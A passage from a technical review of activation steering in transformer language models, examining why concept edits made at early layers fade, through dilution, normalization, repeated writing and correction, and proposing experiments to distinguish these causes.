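| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 |

The edits severely damaged the models' predictions. Pythia 6.9B's error exceeded the 2.66 bits expected from predicting tokens by their overall frequency, without context. These models therefore depend heavily on part of speech, or on information that the edits removed along with it. This fits the idea that BERT copes with removal at one layer because other layers restore the concept, but the experiments used different models and tasks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

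### Happiness in Llama 3.1

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's judgement of a story changes from sentence to sentence. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights compressed to 4 bits. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad or frightening the story was. They also trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the residual stream at the end of the story so far, before the model had seen the question.

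The researchers added the happiness probe's direction to the residual stream to try to make the model rate a story as happier. An edit at layer 8 changed the probe readings there, but the effect disappeared within a few layers and the model's ratings didn't change. When they edited layers 7 to 14 instead, the effect lasted to the output. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the edits in this comparison, and, as in Othello-GPT, editing more layers also makes the total edit larger.

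Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair by later layers. Repeated writing alone wouldn't remove the effect from a linear reading along a fixed direction. But each layer has its own probe, so the later probes may read different directions.

Norm growth could also weaken the edit's effect on the probe readings. If the stream doubles in length and its content stays in proportion, a probe needs weights half as large to give the same rating, so an edit of fixed size changes its reading half as much. A few layers of typical growth probably wouldn't erase the effect, so correction or a change of direction is more likely. Which of the two happened can't be determined from the probe readings.

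The researchers also steered the model with the difference between the average hidden states for two contrasting sets of texts, and these vectors worked at a single layer. This makes it doubtful that later layers simply restore the original happiness judgement from the story whatever the edit, because they should then have undone this edit too. The vectors may have been longer than the probe edits, or they may have changed parts of the stream that the model relies on more.

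### Layers that oppose the layer before them

To tell whether later layers correct an earlier one, a researcher has to change what the earlier layer writes and see whether the later layers' writes change in response. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for neighbouring layers. They first noticed that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's write tended to point partly against the write of the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions.

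A negative cosine alone doesn't prove that one layer responds to another, so the researchers rescaled the earlier layer's write. They replaced its usual write $a$ with $(1+\alpha)a$ in the stream they gave the next layer, with $\alpha$ between −1 and 1. The larger they made the write, the more strongly the next layer's write pointed against it, in a nearly linear relationship, so this is correction rather than repeated writing.

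Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the earlier layer's write entirely. In some cases, most clearly in the early layers, the next layer then wrote partly in the same direction as the missing write, so it must have used other information in the stream. Patrawala and colleagues note that removing a whole write puts the model in an unusual state, and that this compensation may involve a separate mechanism.

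They also estimated how the next layer responds to small changes along the 50 directions that contributed most to the earlier layer's write. If the layer responds to a change $\delta$ by writing $\lambda\delta$, the total change in the stream becomes $(1+\lambda)\delta$. Where one layer opposed another, the values of $\lambda$ clustered around −1 and 0.5, so a small edit would vanish after one layer in some directions and grow by half in others. Most values were near zero where neighbouring layers didn't oppose each other.

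This could explain why the happiness edit disappeared so quickly. Most of Patrawala and colleagues' results come from Llama 3.1 8B, and layer 8 is in the part of the network where the opposition is strongest. If the next layers tend to cancel the probe's direction but not the difference between averages, only the probe edit would fade. Neither study tested this. Patrawala and colleagues also rescaled the model's own writes, which later layers may process differently from a vector that a researcher adds.

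The same mechanism may not explain the reverted disc in Othello-GPT. Patrawala and colleagues didn't find the pattern in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. It also develops during training. In the language model OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and began to appear by 21%. A small GPT-style model trained on a board game therefore may not have it.

### An edit that later layers use

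An edited concept doesn't always return, even when the original value is easy to find. Shih and colleagues designed their move-tracking task so they could tell which value the model computes from. Each state has a visible part that depends only on which moves have occurred and a hidden bit that depends on their order. After each move, the model writes one token for the visible part and one for the hidden bit.

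The researchers edited the stream at the hidden-bit token, at layer 12 of 28, without changing the token itself. They added the difference between the average streams for the two values of the bit, restricted to 16 of the stream's 3,584 dimensions:

$$h \leftarrow h + \Pi_U\left(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\right)$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the average stream for the original state, $\mu(\tilde s)$ is the average for the state with the hidden bit flipped, and $\Pi_U$ projects onto the 16 dimensions. The text still showed the old bit, along with all the earlier moves and states, so a later layer could in principle have recomputed the original value.

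Usually this didn't happen. The model applied the next move to the edited state in the 80% and 91% of cases mentioned earlier, and a second model, Mistral-7B, did so in 93% and 94%. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the predicted state changed to match. They also copied in the stream from another sequence, in which the flipped state had led to a different next state. The model still followed the current move in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 90% under the other, so the edit did not just supply a ready-made answer.

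They also traced how the edit reached the prediction. Under one set of rules, blocking a single attention connection at layer 22, from the edited token to the position that predicts the next hidden bit, removed 94% of the effect. So the edited value was still available ten layers after the edit. Under the other set of rules, the effect was more spread out, and blocking four connections removed about 69%.

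This persistence may depend on how the model learned the task. The original pretrained model and a version trained only to give the final answer performed at chance on the same test. Only the model trained to write down every state used the edited value. It had learned to store the state at one token and read it from there, so later layers may not have needed to recompute it. Othello-GPT, by contrast, has to compute the board from the whole list of moves.

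Shih and colleagues also let the model write its own sequence of states, and kept the cases in which it had made no mistake up to the edited token. The final answer followed the edited state in 72% of these cases under one set of rules and 85% under the other. Once the model had written a new state based on the edit, it could continue from that text, so these results don't show that the original edit lasted until the end.

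The study doesn't distinguish repeated writing from correction, because in most cases the original value didn't return. In the remaining 20% and 9% of cases, the model's prediction matched the original state, but the study didn't examine whether later layers had rewritten the bit or the edit had been too weak.

### Copying one layer's state from another prompt

Shih and colleagues also tested whether a one-layer edit works if the new state comes from the model itself. They gave a Llama model ten examples of English-to-Spanish translation and a Qwen model ten examples of changing present-tense verbs to the past tense. Each prompt had a version with correct answers and a version with the answers shuffled. The researchers ran the shuffled version and replaced the stream at its last position with the stream from the correct version.

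Replacing the stream at only one layer, near layer 8, had almost no effect. In Qwen it produced 1.4% of the improvement from replacing the stream at that layer and every later one, and in Llama it slightly lowered the score. Later layers may have read the shuffled examples again, since the edit left the earlier positions unchanged. Or the last position may not yet have contained much information about the task by layer 8, leaving little to copy.

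The comparison with editing every later layer doesn't show why the one-layer edit failed, because replacing the last position's stream after the final layer guarantees the same prediction as the correct prompt, whatever the earlier edits did. The one-layer edit could have failed because of repeated writing, correction, or an edit that contained too little of the concept.

A much larger steering vector did work at one layer. It was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' streams in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and it produced 54% and 82% of the reference improvement. The researchers then added such vectors at their usual layers and subtracted them at later layers, using two models and four tasks. When they subtracted the vector soon after adding it, the task-specific effect disappeared. By the difference identity, subtracting the vector leaves only the changes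 that the edit caused in the writes of the layers in between. Those changes alone didn't produce the effect, so it still depended on the vector itself being in the stream.

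## Whether early perturbations shrink or grow in practice

One test added noise at a single layer and measured how far apart the edited and unedited streams were at each later layer. Noise added at early layers mostly grew. If norm growth were enough to make early edits fade, this noise should have faded too, because norm growth would affect any added vector, whether or not it encodes a concept.

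### Random noise in LLaMA-2-7B

Pruning a layer introduces an error, which the remaining layers then process. To see what happens to such errors, Jing and colleagues added noise to the output of a single layer in LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 32 layers, and ran the rest of the model normally:

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \eta\,\|h_\ell\|\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is random Gaussian noise, drawn for all tokens at once and scaled to a total length of 1, so $\eta$ is the relative size of the edit. The researchers set $\eta$ to 0.01, about the size of the error that pruning causes, and measured the relative size and the cosine distance at every later layer.

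When Jing and colleagues added noise to early layers, it usually grew relative to the stream. When they added it to middle and late layers, both measures fell steadily until the last layer. Layers only a few positions apart sometimes gave quite different results, so depth alone doesn't determine the outcome. They summarize each layer by dividing the noise's relative size at the last layer by its relative size where they added it. A ratio below 1 means the later layers absorbed some of the noise. The ratios followed the same broad pattern in the other models they tested, though the amount of absorption varied.

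Noise a hundred times smaller ($\eta = 0.0001$) grew relative to the stream all the way to the final layer instead of being absorbed, whether it was added at layer 1, 12 or 24.

Jing and colleagues think the difference comes from how layers respond to small and large changes. When a change is tiny, each layer acts on it almost linearly, like multiplication by the layer's Jacobian. The noise grows with depth if these matrices stretch it more than they shrink it. With larger noise, the nonlinear effects of normalization, the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, and activation functions that level off also matter. They suggest that these parts pull an unusual state back towards the kind the model learned to produce.

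### How much of this could be dilution

Jing and colleagues found that noise added in early layers usually grew relative to the residual stream. Dilution alone would have reduced the noise's share of the stream by the same proportion whatever its initial size, and would have reduced it most for the earliest noise. Later layers must therefore have changed what they added to the stream, enough that the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed streams grew faster than the stream itself.

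Dilution could still explain much of the absorption in the middle and late layers. Jing and colleagues call this absorption active, partly because they take the falling cosine distance to show the stream turning back towards its original direction. But when noise is small and at right angles to the stream, the cosine distance is roughly half the square of the noise's size relative to the stream. A growing stream would therefore make both measures fall even if the noise stayed the same. Dilution explains the differences between nearby layers less well, since the norm usually changes little from one layer to the next.

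Rounding may also explain why very small noise grows. The researchers ran their models in FP16, a 16-bit number format that can round each value by up to about 0.05%, five times the relative size of their smallest noise. Once two runs differ at all, they also round differently, which adds a new difference at each step.

Rounding could explain the change from growth to absorption, although Jing and colleagues argue that the change is too smooth to be a numerical artifact. Suppose the network halves any noise by the last layer, and rounding adds a separate difference of 0.03%. Noise of 1% would end at about 0.5%, while noise of 0.01% would end at about 0.03%, three times its original size. Between those sizes, the ratio of final to original noise would change smoothly. Repeating the measurement in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much of the growth comes from rounding.

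How well the noise was matched across layers is also uncertain. The researchers scaled it to a norm pooled over all tokens. If a few tokens have massive activations, as in the Llama models Sun and colleagues studied, those tokens could dominate the pooled norm from an early layer onwards. Noise equal to 1% of that norm would then be much more than 1% of the stream's norm at an ordinary token. Middle layers may therefore have received stronger noise than the first layers, and the researchers report that stronger noise is easier to absorb.

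The growth of early noise at the 1% size is therefore the firmest result, since neither dilution nor rounding would produce it.

The ratios also seem to help predict the effects of errors that aren't random, such as those from pruning. Jing and colleagues used them to adjust how many weights to prune from each layer, removing fewer where noise tended to grow. At 70% pruning, this lowered LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 30.55 to 23.19 under one pruning method, while random adjustments raised it to 36.72 on average. The improvement was smaller in most other models, and in a few cases the adjustment made the pruned model worse.

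### A tiny change at the input

*Chaos in reason* measured absolute size instead. In a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a small random change to a single token's embedding grew quickly, levelled off and then shrank in the last layers. Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, behaved similarly. The study perturbed only the embedding, so it didn't compare edits made at different layers.

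In the middle layers, the difference was almost exactly proportional in size to the original change. A fitted power law had an exponent of 0.993, where 1 would be exact proportionality. This fits the linear behaviour that Jing and colleagues propose for small noise. Below a certain size, however, shrinking the original change no longer shrank the later difference. The researchers attribute this floor to FP16 rounding, which makes it more plausible that rounding also affected the results for the smallest noise in LLaMA-2-7B.

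They also calculated how much each part of the network can lengthen a perturbation. Both attention and the MLP could lengthen some perturbations in every layer. Averaged over random directions, the MLP lengthened them in all but the first few layers. But the measured difference grew fastest in those first few layers, so the MLP's average effect doesn't explain that growth. Normalization might explain it, because it enlarges differences when the stream's typical coordinate is below 1, and the stream is usually shortest near the input.

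A perturbation can grow quickly in absolute size without growing in relative size, since the residual stream's norm may grow just as quickly. The decline in the last layers is more informative, because dilution alone would leave the absolute difference unchanged. Later layers must therefore have changed their writes in a way that partly cancelled the difference. The researchers interpret this as the model converging on its next-token prediction.

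A perturbation can also last a long time without affecting the output. In about 90% of run pairs, the model at first generated the same tokens with and without the perturbation. Then one token differed, and the two texts quickly diverged. When the researchers limited the model's attention window, some pairs never diverged, because the perturbed prompt left the window before any token had changed.

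### Scrambling the stream at two depths

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* compares early and late edits more directly, by making the same kind of edit at two depths. It tested ten instruction-tuned models on 84 prompts that ranged from stories to code. The edit preserved the direction of the predicted token and a small number of directions along which prompts differ most. It scrambled the rest, more than 99% of the stream's dimensions, by randomly shuffling coordinates and flipping signs, which kept the length of the scrambled part the same. A milder edit halved the length of that part without changing its direction.

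The researcher made each edit once, at one position, just before the model generated its first token. The model then generated up to 64 tokens, taking the most likely token at each step.

| Edit | Depth | First token changed | Average position of first change (from 0) | Output identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | about 12% | 64.8% | 4.1 | 6.1% |
| Scrambled | about 70% | 83.3% | 1.5 | 9.6% |
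| Halved | about 12% | 12.4% | 18.0 | 38.8% |
| Halved | about 70% | 28.5% | 10.4 | 47.4% |

The averages in the fourth column leave out identical outputs.

Scrambling at the later depth changed the first token more often, which the paper attributes to fewer layers being left to absorb the edit. But early scrambling left slightly fewer outputs identical than late scrambling, and the same was true of halving. Early edits therefore took longer to show up in the text, but they changed it at least as often. Results also varied a lot between models, with a standard deviation for immediate changes of 25.5 percentage points after early scrambling and 11.3 after late scrambling.

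Attention could account for both results. The edit covered only one position, so after an early scramble, attention could still bring back information from the rest of the prompt in the many layers that followed. That would help the model produce its usual first token. But an early scramble also alters the stream at that position in nearly every layer, and later tokens can attend to any of those altered states. A late scramble alters only the last 30% or so of layers. This might be why fewer outputs stayed the same after early edits.

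The early and late scrambles were roughly matched in relative size. Shuffling and flipping signs produces a vector nearly at right angles to the original, so at either depth the edit was about $\sqrt 2$ times as long as the part it scrambled. In absolute terms, the late edit was larger wherever that part had grown. In relative terms, both edits were on the order of a hundred times larger than the 1% noise in LLaMA-2-7B, so little can be inferred from one experiment about the other. Even with edits this large, only 2.5% of the continuations after early scrambling were repetitive, incoherent or otherwise broken. The models could apparently still get much of what they needed from other positions.

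### Growing in size while losing the concept

The growth of early noise seems to conflict with the experiments in which early concept edits faded. But noise experiments measure the size of the whole difference, and a concept edit can fade even while that difference grows. If $p$ is the direction that encodes the concept at layer $k$, the share of the stream that the difference contributes along $p$ is

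$$\frac{|p\cdot\Delta_k|}{\|p\|\,\|h_k\|} = \frac{\|\Delta_k\|}{\|h_k\|}\,|\cos\theta_k|$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between $p$ and the difference $\Delta_k$. Suppose an edit starts at 5% of the stream, entirely along the concept's direction. Later layers respond to it, and the difference grows to 10% of the stream, but its cosine with the concept's direction falls from 1 to 0.1. The concept's share is now only 1%. Jing and colleagues would record a perturbation that had doubled, while a probe for the concept would register a fifth of the original share.

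This can happen without any layer restoring the old value. For example, an edit to sentiment might change which positions several attention heads attend to, and those heads might then copy in content unrelated to sentiment, which would make the difference grow.

An edit can still change the output as intended after the difference between the edited and unedited activations has turned away from the concept's direction. Later layers may have already used the concept and written the result in other directions. Checking whether an edit has lost its meaning therefore requires measuring its effect on the output as well as the direction of the difference.

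### Steering vectors trained at each layer

An experiment with steering vectors shows that direction alone can be misleading. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained steering vectors to make two models better at mathematics. In each run, they added one vector at one layer and trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, keeping the model's weights fixed. They repeated this for every layer. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with layers numbered from 0.

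| Setup | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Vector at the first layer | 35.1% | 21.0% |
| Vector at the best layer | 40.1% (layer 16) | 24.7% (layer 9) |
| Vector at the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| Vectors at every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| Ordinary training of all weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

In Qwen, a vector at the first layer achieved about 70% of the improvement from training all the weights. Layers 0 to 22 each reached between 35.1% and 40.1%. In both models the last layer did worse than the first, the opposite of what one would expect if early edits generally faded.

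Sinii and colleagues then asked whether an early vector works by turning into the vector that training finds at a later layer. They measured the shift each vector caused in the stream at every later layer and compared it with the vector trained there. In Qwen, the shift caused by the layer 0 vector had a cosine of 0.31 with the layer 1 vector, 0.08 with the layer 14 vector and 0.02 with the vectors at layers 23 to 25. The early edit had almost completely disappeared by that last comparison, yet it raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points.

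At each layer, however, the shifts from a given vector still pointed partly in the same direction across tokens, with an average cosine of about 0.3 or more to their mean. The average shifts from different starting layers also became similar by the end of the network. For any two vectors from layers 0 to 26, the cosine between their final average shifts was at least 0.75. The last layer's vector was an exception, with a cosine of only about 0.21 to the others. So edits that look unrelated in the middle of a network can produce much the same change at the output.

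The researchers tested whether many unrelated directions would work equally well at a given layer, since the low cosines would then mean little. They trained two new vectors at layers 14 and 15, constrained to be orthogonal to the originals, and neither matched the original's accuracy. They conclude that vectors at different layers work through different mechanisms, although the similar final shifts suggest that these mechanisms partly converge.

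Vectors at layers 23 and 24 in Qwen were exceptions, reaching only about 21%, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. Sinii and colleagues inserted the layer 24 vector at successive points inside layer 25 and recovered most of the lost accuracy once they added it after that layer's first normalizer. This is direct evidence that a normalizer weakened an edit, but the edit was at a late layer. Vectors from earlier layers also reach that normalizer, so the layers in between have presumably converted them into something it affects less.

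These trained early vectors have advantages that a typical concept edit lacks. Training optimized each vector's length as well as its direction, so the comparison across layers isn't matched for size. It also optimized each vector for its effect after passing through all the later layers, whereas a probe edit is based only on the layer where it is made. The vectors are also applied again at every token the model generates.

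The goal may also have been easier to maintain. Later layers can use the evidence in a prompt about a dreadful film to restore negative sentiment, but a mathematics problem contains no comparable evidence that the model should answer incorrectly. Some of the improvement came from how answers began. Starting Qwen's answer with "To" raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points without any vector, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector.

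### A rotation that lasts

In one experiment with board-game models, an early edit changed nearly everything the model represented, and the change lasted. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained 8-layer transformers like Othello-GPT on pairs of related games. One pair was ordinary Othello and Iago, which has the same rules but shuffles the tokens that stand for the squares. The model therefore receives completely different input for the same position depending on which game's notation is used.

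The researchers collected the model's hidden states for matching Othello and Iago games and found the single rotation $\Omega$ that best mapped the Othello states to the Iago states. They then gave the model new Othello games, rotated the stream at one layer, and tested whether the model predicted the right moves in Iago's notation. On their scale, perfect predictions score 1 and random guesses score 0. Without the rotation, the model scored −2.9 because it was confidently predicting Othello tokens. With the rotation at any one of layers 1 to 7, it predicted moves almost perfectly. For comparison, it scored 0.991 on games written in Iago's notation.

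The same rotation worked at all seven layers, so an early edit was about as effective as one near the end. Chawla and colleagues probably rotated every position, since they fitted the rotation on hidden states from all positions and describe applying it to the layer's residual stream without singling one out. If so, the edit changes a complete cut, and later layers have no unrotated copy from which to restore the Othello notation. If they rotated only the last position, the result would be more surprising, because attention could still read Othello tokens at every other position.

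Dilution can't weaken this edit much either. Once the stream resembles one produced by an Iago game, later layers write what they would write for such a game, which reinforces the edit. An added vector can also be reinforced this way, but only if it changes what later layers write.

A narrower edit in *MetaOthello* worked at only one layer. Another model learned both Othello and a variant in which fewer discs flip. Many sequences of moves are legal in both games, so the model has to infer the game from the moves. Adding a vector pointing from one game towards the other made the model favour moves from the variant when applied at layer 5, but had little effect at layers 1 to 4 and 6 to 8.

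The early edits probably came before the model had computed which game it was playing. In layers 1 to 4, a probe for the game's identity did no better than one given only the list of moves. Most of the information appeared when the layer 4 MLP strengthened a weak earlier signal and a layer 5 attention head passed it on. A vector added at layer 2 would have to persist through that step, or change it, to have any effect.

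In a third pairing, where the second game had different rules for legal moves and removed captured pieces from the board, the best depth was much earlier. The same kind of vector worked at layers 2 and 3 but had essentially no effect at layer 5. Steering at layer 2 also affected later layers. At layer 5, a probe's accuracy at reading the board under the second game's rules rose from 67.1% to 77.4%. The researchers think the model settles on one game early in this pairing because sequences legal in both quickly become very rare, so by layer 5 it is too late to change which board the model tracks.

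### From random noise to concept edits

Random noise spreads over thousands of directions, so its change in length reflects an average across them, while a concept edit may follow only one. Patrawala and colleagues found that, where neighbouring layers oppose each other, the next layer tends to cancel a small change in some directions and enlarge it by half in others. If half the directions behaved each way, random noise would change in length by a factor of $\sqrt{(0^2 + 1.5^2)/2} \approx 1.06$, and the layer would seem to have little effect. A concept edit along a single direction would vanish or grow by 50%, depending on the direction.

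Attention could also shrink noise even where it would let a steering vector through. Jing and colleagues drew separate noise for each token, so if a head averages evenly over 100 tokens, much of the noise cancels, leaving about a tenth of its original length. A steering vector that is the same at all 100 positions doesn't cancel.

The size of the perturbation also matters. The researchers studied noise of 1% or less because that is the range relevant to pruning, and they report that random noise is a good enough substitute for pruning errors. Many concept edits are far larger. If larger perturbations are easier to absorb, early concept edits might shrink even in layers where 1% noise grows.

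However, their explanation depends on the noise producing unusual states, which the network then moves back towards familiar ones. It wouldn't apply to an edit that moves the stream to a state the model might have reached on its own. Iago's rotation is one such edit, and the hidden-bit edit by Shih and colleagues, which usually lasted, may be another.

The best check is to compare a concept edit with a random vector of the same length at the same layer, as Rulli and colleagues did for their progress concept. For that concept, a random vector changed the output roughly as much as the concept edit in early layers, but less in late layers.

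## How to tell the causes apart and adapt the edit

Each cause of fading calls for a different remedy. A larger edit can offset dilution, for example, but it does little against a later layer that cancels whatever change it receives. To find the cause, a researcher can take an edit that fails at an early layer but works at a later one, change one thing at a time, and see which change makes it work at the early layer.

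Dilution and a normalizer's division by the stream's norm are the same loss, so no test can separate them. An edit that makes up 5% of the stream also makes up 5% of the normalized copy. It is possible, however, to isolate how the normalizers respond to the edit itself. They remove any part of the edit that is parallel to the stream, and when the edit increases the stream's norm, they shrink every other feature.

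The table gives the predicted result of each test, compared with an ordinary run of the early edit. The last column covers the alternative explanation that nothing faded because later layers could never use the edited direction at that depth.

| Test | Dilution | Normalizers react to the edit | Repeated writing | Correction | Direction never usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the early edit | Effect returns | Little gain, and other features weaken | Effect returns once the edit outweighs the later writes | Effect returns partly or not at all | No effect until the output breaks down |
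| Freeze later normalizers | No change | Effect returns | No change | Little change | No change |
| Freeze later writes | Same concept reading | Nearly the same reading | Same reading | Edited reading survives | Same reading, and the output still doesn't follow it |
| Edit every position and every copy of the concept | Little change | Little change | Old value stops returning | Old value stops returning if it came from those copies | Works only if the wider edit includes a usable direction |
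| Spread the same total length over several layers | Same final share | Stronger, because shorter edits distort less | Same final reading | Stronger than a single edit | Works only from the layer where the direction becomes usable |

These predictions follow from the definitions of the causes. In published experiments, researchers have scaled edits to the local norm, covered redundant copies and repeated edits across layers. The two freezing tests follow from the difference identity and the normalization formula, although Rushing and Nanda's "direct effect" uses the same idea as freezing later writes.

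### Changing the edit's length

Early and late edits often differ in length, so it makes sense to equalize that before anything else. If $u$ is the unit vector along the edit, then

$$\delta = \alpha\,\|h_\ell\|\,u$$

makes the edit the same fraction $\alpha$ of the stream at every layer. The next sublayer then reads an equally large change wherever the researcher makes the edit. If the concept reading returns to its old value within two or three layers, dilution can't be the reason, because the stream has barely grown.

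An early edit of this size still makes up a smaller share of the final stream than a late one does. The researcher should therefore also lengthen it towards the absolute length of the late edit that works. If the effect returns, dilution could have caused the fading, though a long enough edit can also outweigh repeated writing by later layers.

If the effect doesn't return, the result is harder to interpret, because the edit may have reached the later layers but weakened the prompt's features too much for those layers to use. In the earlier example, matching the late edit means adding a vector of norm 98 to a stream of norm 100, which shrinks every other feature in the normalized copy by about 29%.

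Testing a steering vector at only one length can also mislead. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for a simplified model that as the vector gets longer, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. They saw the same pattern in real language models, even when they steered early layers. An early edit that looks weak at one length may therefore be using a vector that is too short or too long.

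One suggested way to choose an edit's strength is to first find the strength at which the output breaks down, for instance because nearly all the probability goes to a few tokens. The researcher then searches below that limit for the strength that brings out the concept most without losing too much quality. Edits far above the limit aren't informative, because the output no longer depends on the prompt.

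Scaling an edit to the norm doesn't always improve it. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, each with its own direction. A small trained network chooses one feature to amplify at each token that Gemma 2 2B generates. Edits generally worked better in later layers, and large fixed-length edits did harm in early layers. The paper attributes this harm to norm growth, because the residual stream has a smaller norm in early layers, so the same vector is larger relative to it.

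When Cho and colleagues scaled each edit to the norm at its token, accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 41.4%, compared with 55.7% for edits of a fixed length and 54.6% without steering. They think this happened because the small network had learned to choose features for a fixed length. They also varied the length between tokens at one layer, so the result is weak evidence about differences between layers.

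### Freezing the normalizers

To test how the normalizers react to the edit, the researcher first runs the prompt without it and saves the factor by which each later normalizer multiplies the stream at each position. The edited run then uses the saved factors instead of calculating new ones.

Take the stream $(10,0,0)$ and the long edit $(0,10,0)$. Ordinary RMSNorm with a gain of 1 turns the edited stream into $(1.225, 1.225, 0)$. With the saved factor, the sublayer receives $(1.732, 1.732, 0)$, so the first coordinate keeps its original value and the edit has its full effect. With the same factor, an edit of $(1,0,0)$ raises the first coordinate from 1.732 to 1.905, whereas ordinary RMSNorm would remove that edit completely.

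Freezing the normalization factors at their values from the unedited run doesn't undo dilution, because those values still shrink as the stream grows. If the early edit works with the factors frozen, it was failing because it changed them. If the edit pointed along the stream, the researcher can look for a direction closer to perpendicular. If the edit was so large that it weakened other features, several smaller edits at different layers may work better.

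With LayerNorm, the researcher freezes only the standard deviation and leaves the subtraction of the mean in place.

Sinii and colleagues ran a similar test by inserting a late steering vector after a normalizer instead of before it. But this bypasses the whole normalizer, including its division by the stream's norm and its learned gain, so it doesn't isolate the reaction to the edit.

### Freezing the later writes

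If every later sublayer writes exactly what it wrote without the edit, the edited stream at layer $k$ is $h_k + \delta$. This doesn't even require another run: the researcher can add $\delta$ to the saved unedited streams and apply the probe for each layer. The gap between this result and the ordinary edited run is the later layers' total response along the probe's direction $p$:

$$p\cdot(\Delta_k - \delta) = \sum_{j=\ell}^{k-1} p\cdot(\tilde w_j - w_j)$$

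Suppose the unedited reading at a late layer is −10 and the edit adds 8. With frozen writes, the reading is −2. If the ordinary edited run also gives −2, the later layers didn't counteract the edit, even though the reading is negative again. If the ordinary run gives −9, the later layers corrected the edit by removing 7 of the 8 units. The individual terms in the sum show which sublayers removed them.

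When the two runs agree, you can use the unedited writes to tell dilution from repeated writing. Later layers keep adding the old value along $p$ if the cause is repeated writing, but lengthen the stream mostly in other directions if it is dilution alone. An early edit can overcome repeated writing if it is large enough to outweigh everything the later layers will add. If the cause is correction, it may be better to edit after the layers that oppose the change, or in a direction they don't cancel.

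This test should compare concept readings as well as outputs, because freezing every later write also removes the useful responses through which an edit normally takes effect. If the edit is at an earlier token, such as "France" in a question about its capital, it can affect the final token only by changing what attention writes there. With all writes frozen, the answer can't change, even if the edit would otherwise succeed.

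To see how a correction affects the output, researchers can freeze only the sublayers that seem to oppose the edit and let the rest respond. This requires actually running the model, and it combines an edited stream with some writes from the unedited one, which never happens in normal use. Frozen normalizers cause a similar problem because they can give a sublayer an input with a much larger norm than any it received in training. Any change in the output may therefore come from the unusual state itself. Repeating the test with a random edit of the same norm helps to check for this, as does starting with small edits, for which the frozen and ordinary runs differ less.

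### Editing every copy of the concept

If later layers recompute the concept, the researcher needs to find which positions they get it from. The researcher can start by replacing the residual streams at every position in one layer with those from a matching prompt about the opposite concept. Later layers receive information about the prompt only through these streams, so this step mainly checks that the code works. The researcher can then replace fewer and fewer positions and note when the original concept starts to return.

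Editing more positions can strengthen an edit even if no layer was recomputing anything, because attention then has more edited content to bring in. A more direct check is to edit only the positions other than the original one. If the concept reading at the unedited original position changes in later layers, those layers must have brought in information about the concept from other positions.

Redundant copies of the same information within one vector require a different method, such as the dropout probes that Tucker and colleagues used to reach grammatical information in BERT. If an edit made with an ordinary probe fades but an edit of the same norm made with a dropout probe lasts, the later layers were probably using a copy that the ordinary probe missed.

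In either case, the remedy is to edit the information that later layers use to rebuild the concept. When a model generates text, this information can include each new token.

### Repeating the edit at successive layers

The repeated edits that lasted in Othello-GPT and Llama 3.1 don't reveal the cause, because they were probably also longer in total. A fairer test compares one long edit with several short ones that add up to the same length.

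Suppose a researcher adds either 5 units before the first of five layers or 1 unit before each layer. The table shows how much of the edit remains after the last layer, depending on how each layer responds to the difference in its input.

| Response of each layer | One edit of 5 | Five edits of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No response | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Removes 20% of the difference | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Adds 10% to the difference | 8.1 | 6.7 |

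Spreading out the edit helps only if later layers tend to cancel it. If they amplify it, a single early edit works better.

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) edited the stream at four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active together in successive chosen layers and had similar directions. At each chosen layer, they averaged these features' directions and added the result to the stream. They argue that this stops the stream from drifting back to its original path between edits, but they tested the effect on the output, not the drift itself.

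The experiments tested methods for reducing toxic language (on two datasets), anger and sycophancy in both models. CircuitSteer was the only method that produced at least a small reduction in all eight cases without making the text much less fluent. Other methods often did better where they worked. On sycophancy in Llama, for example, a method that edits selected attention heads lowered the average probability of a sycophantic answer by 0.356, compared with 0.156 for CircuitSteer.

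Editing more layers doesn't explain all of the benefit. When Saadatinia and colleagues added ordinary difference-of-means vectors at the same layers, the target behaviour didn't decrease any further and the text became much less fluent. But their evidence that aligned directions and multiple layers are both necessary is mixed. For sycophancy in Gemma, no version worked without both. For sycophancy in Llama, editing a single middle layer lowered the score by 0.193, compared with 0.128 for the full method at the same strength, and damaged fluency less. For toxicity in Gemma, removing the alignment requirement made the reduction slightly larger.

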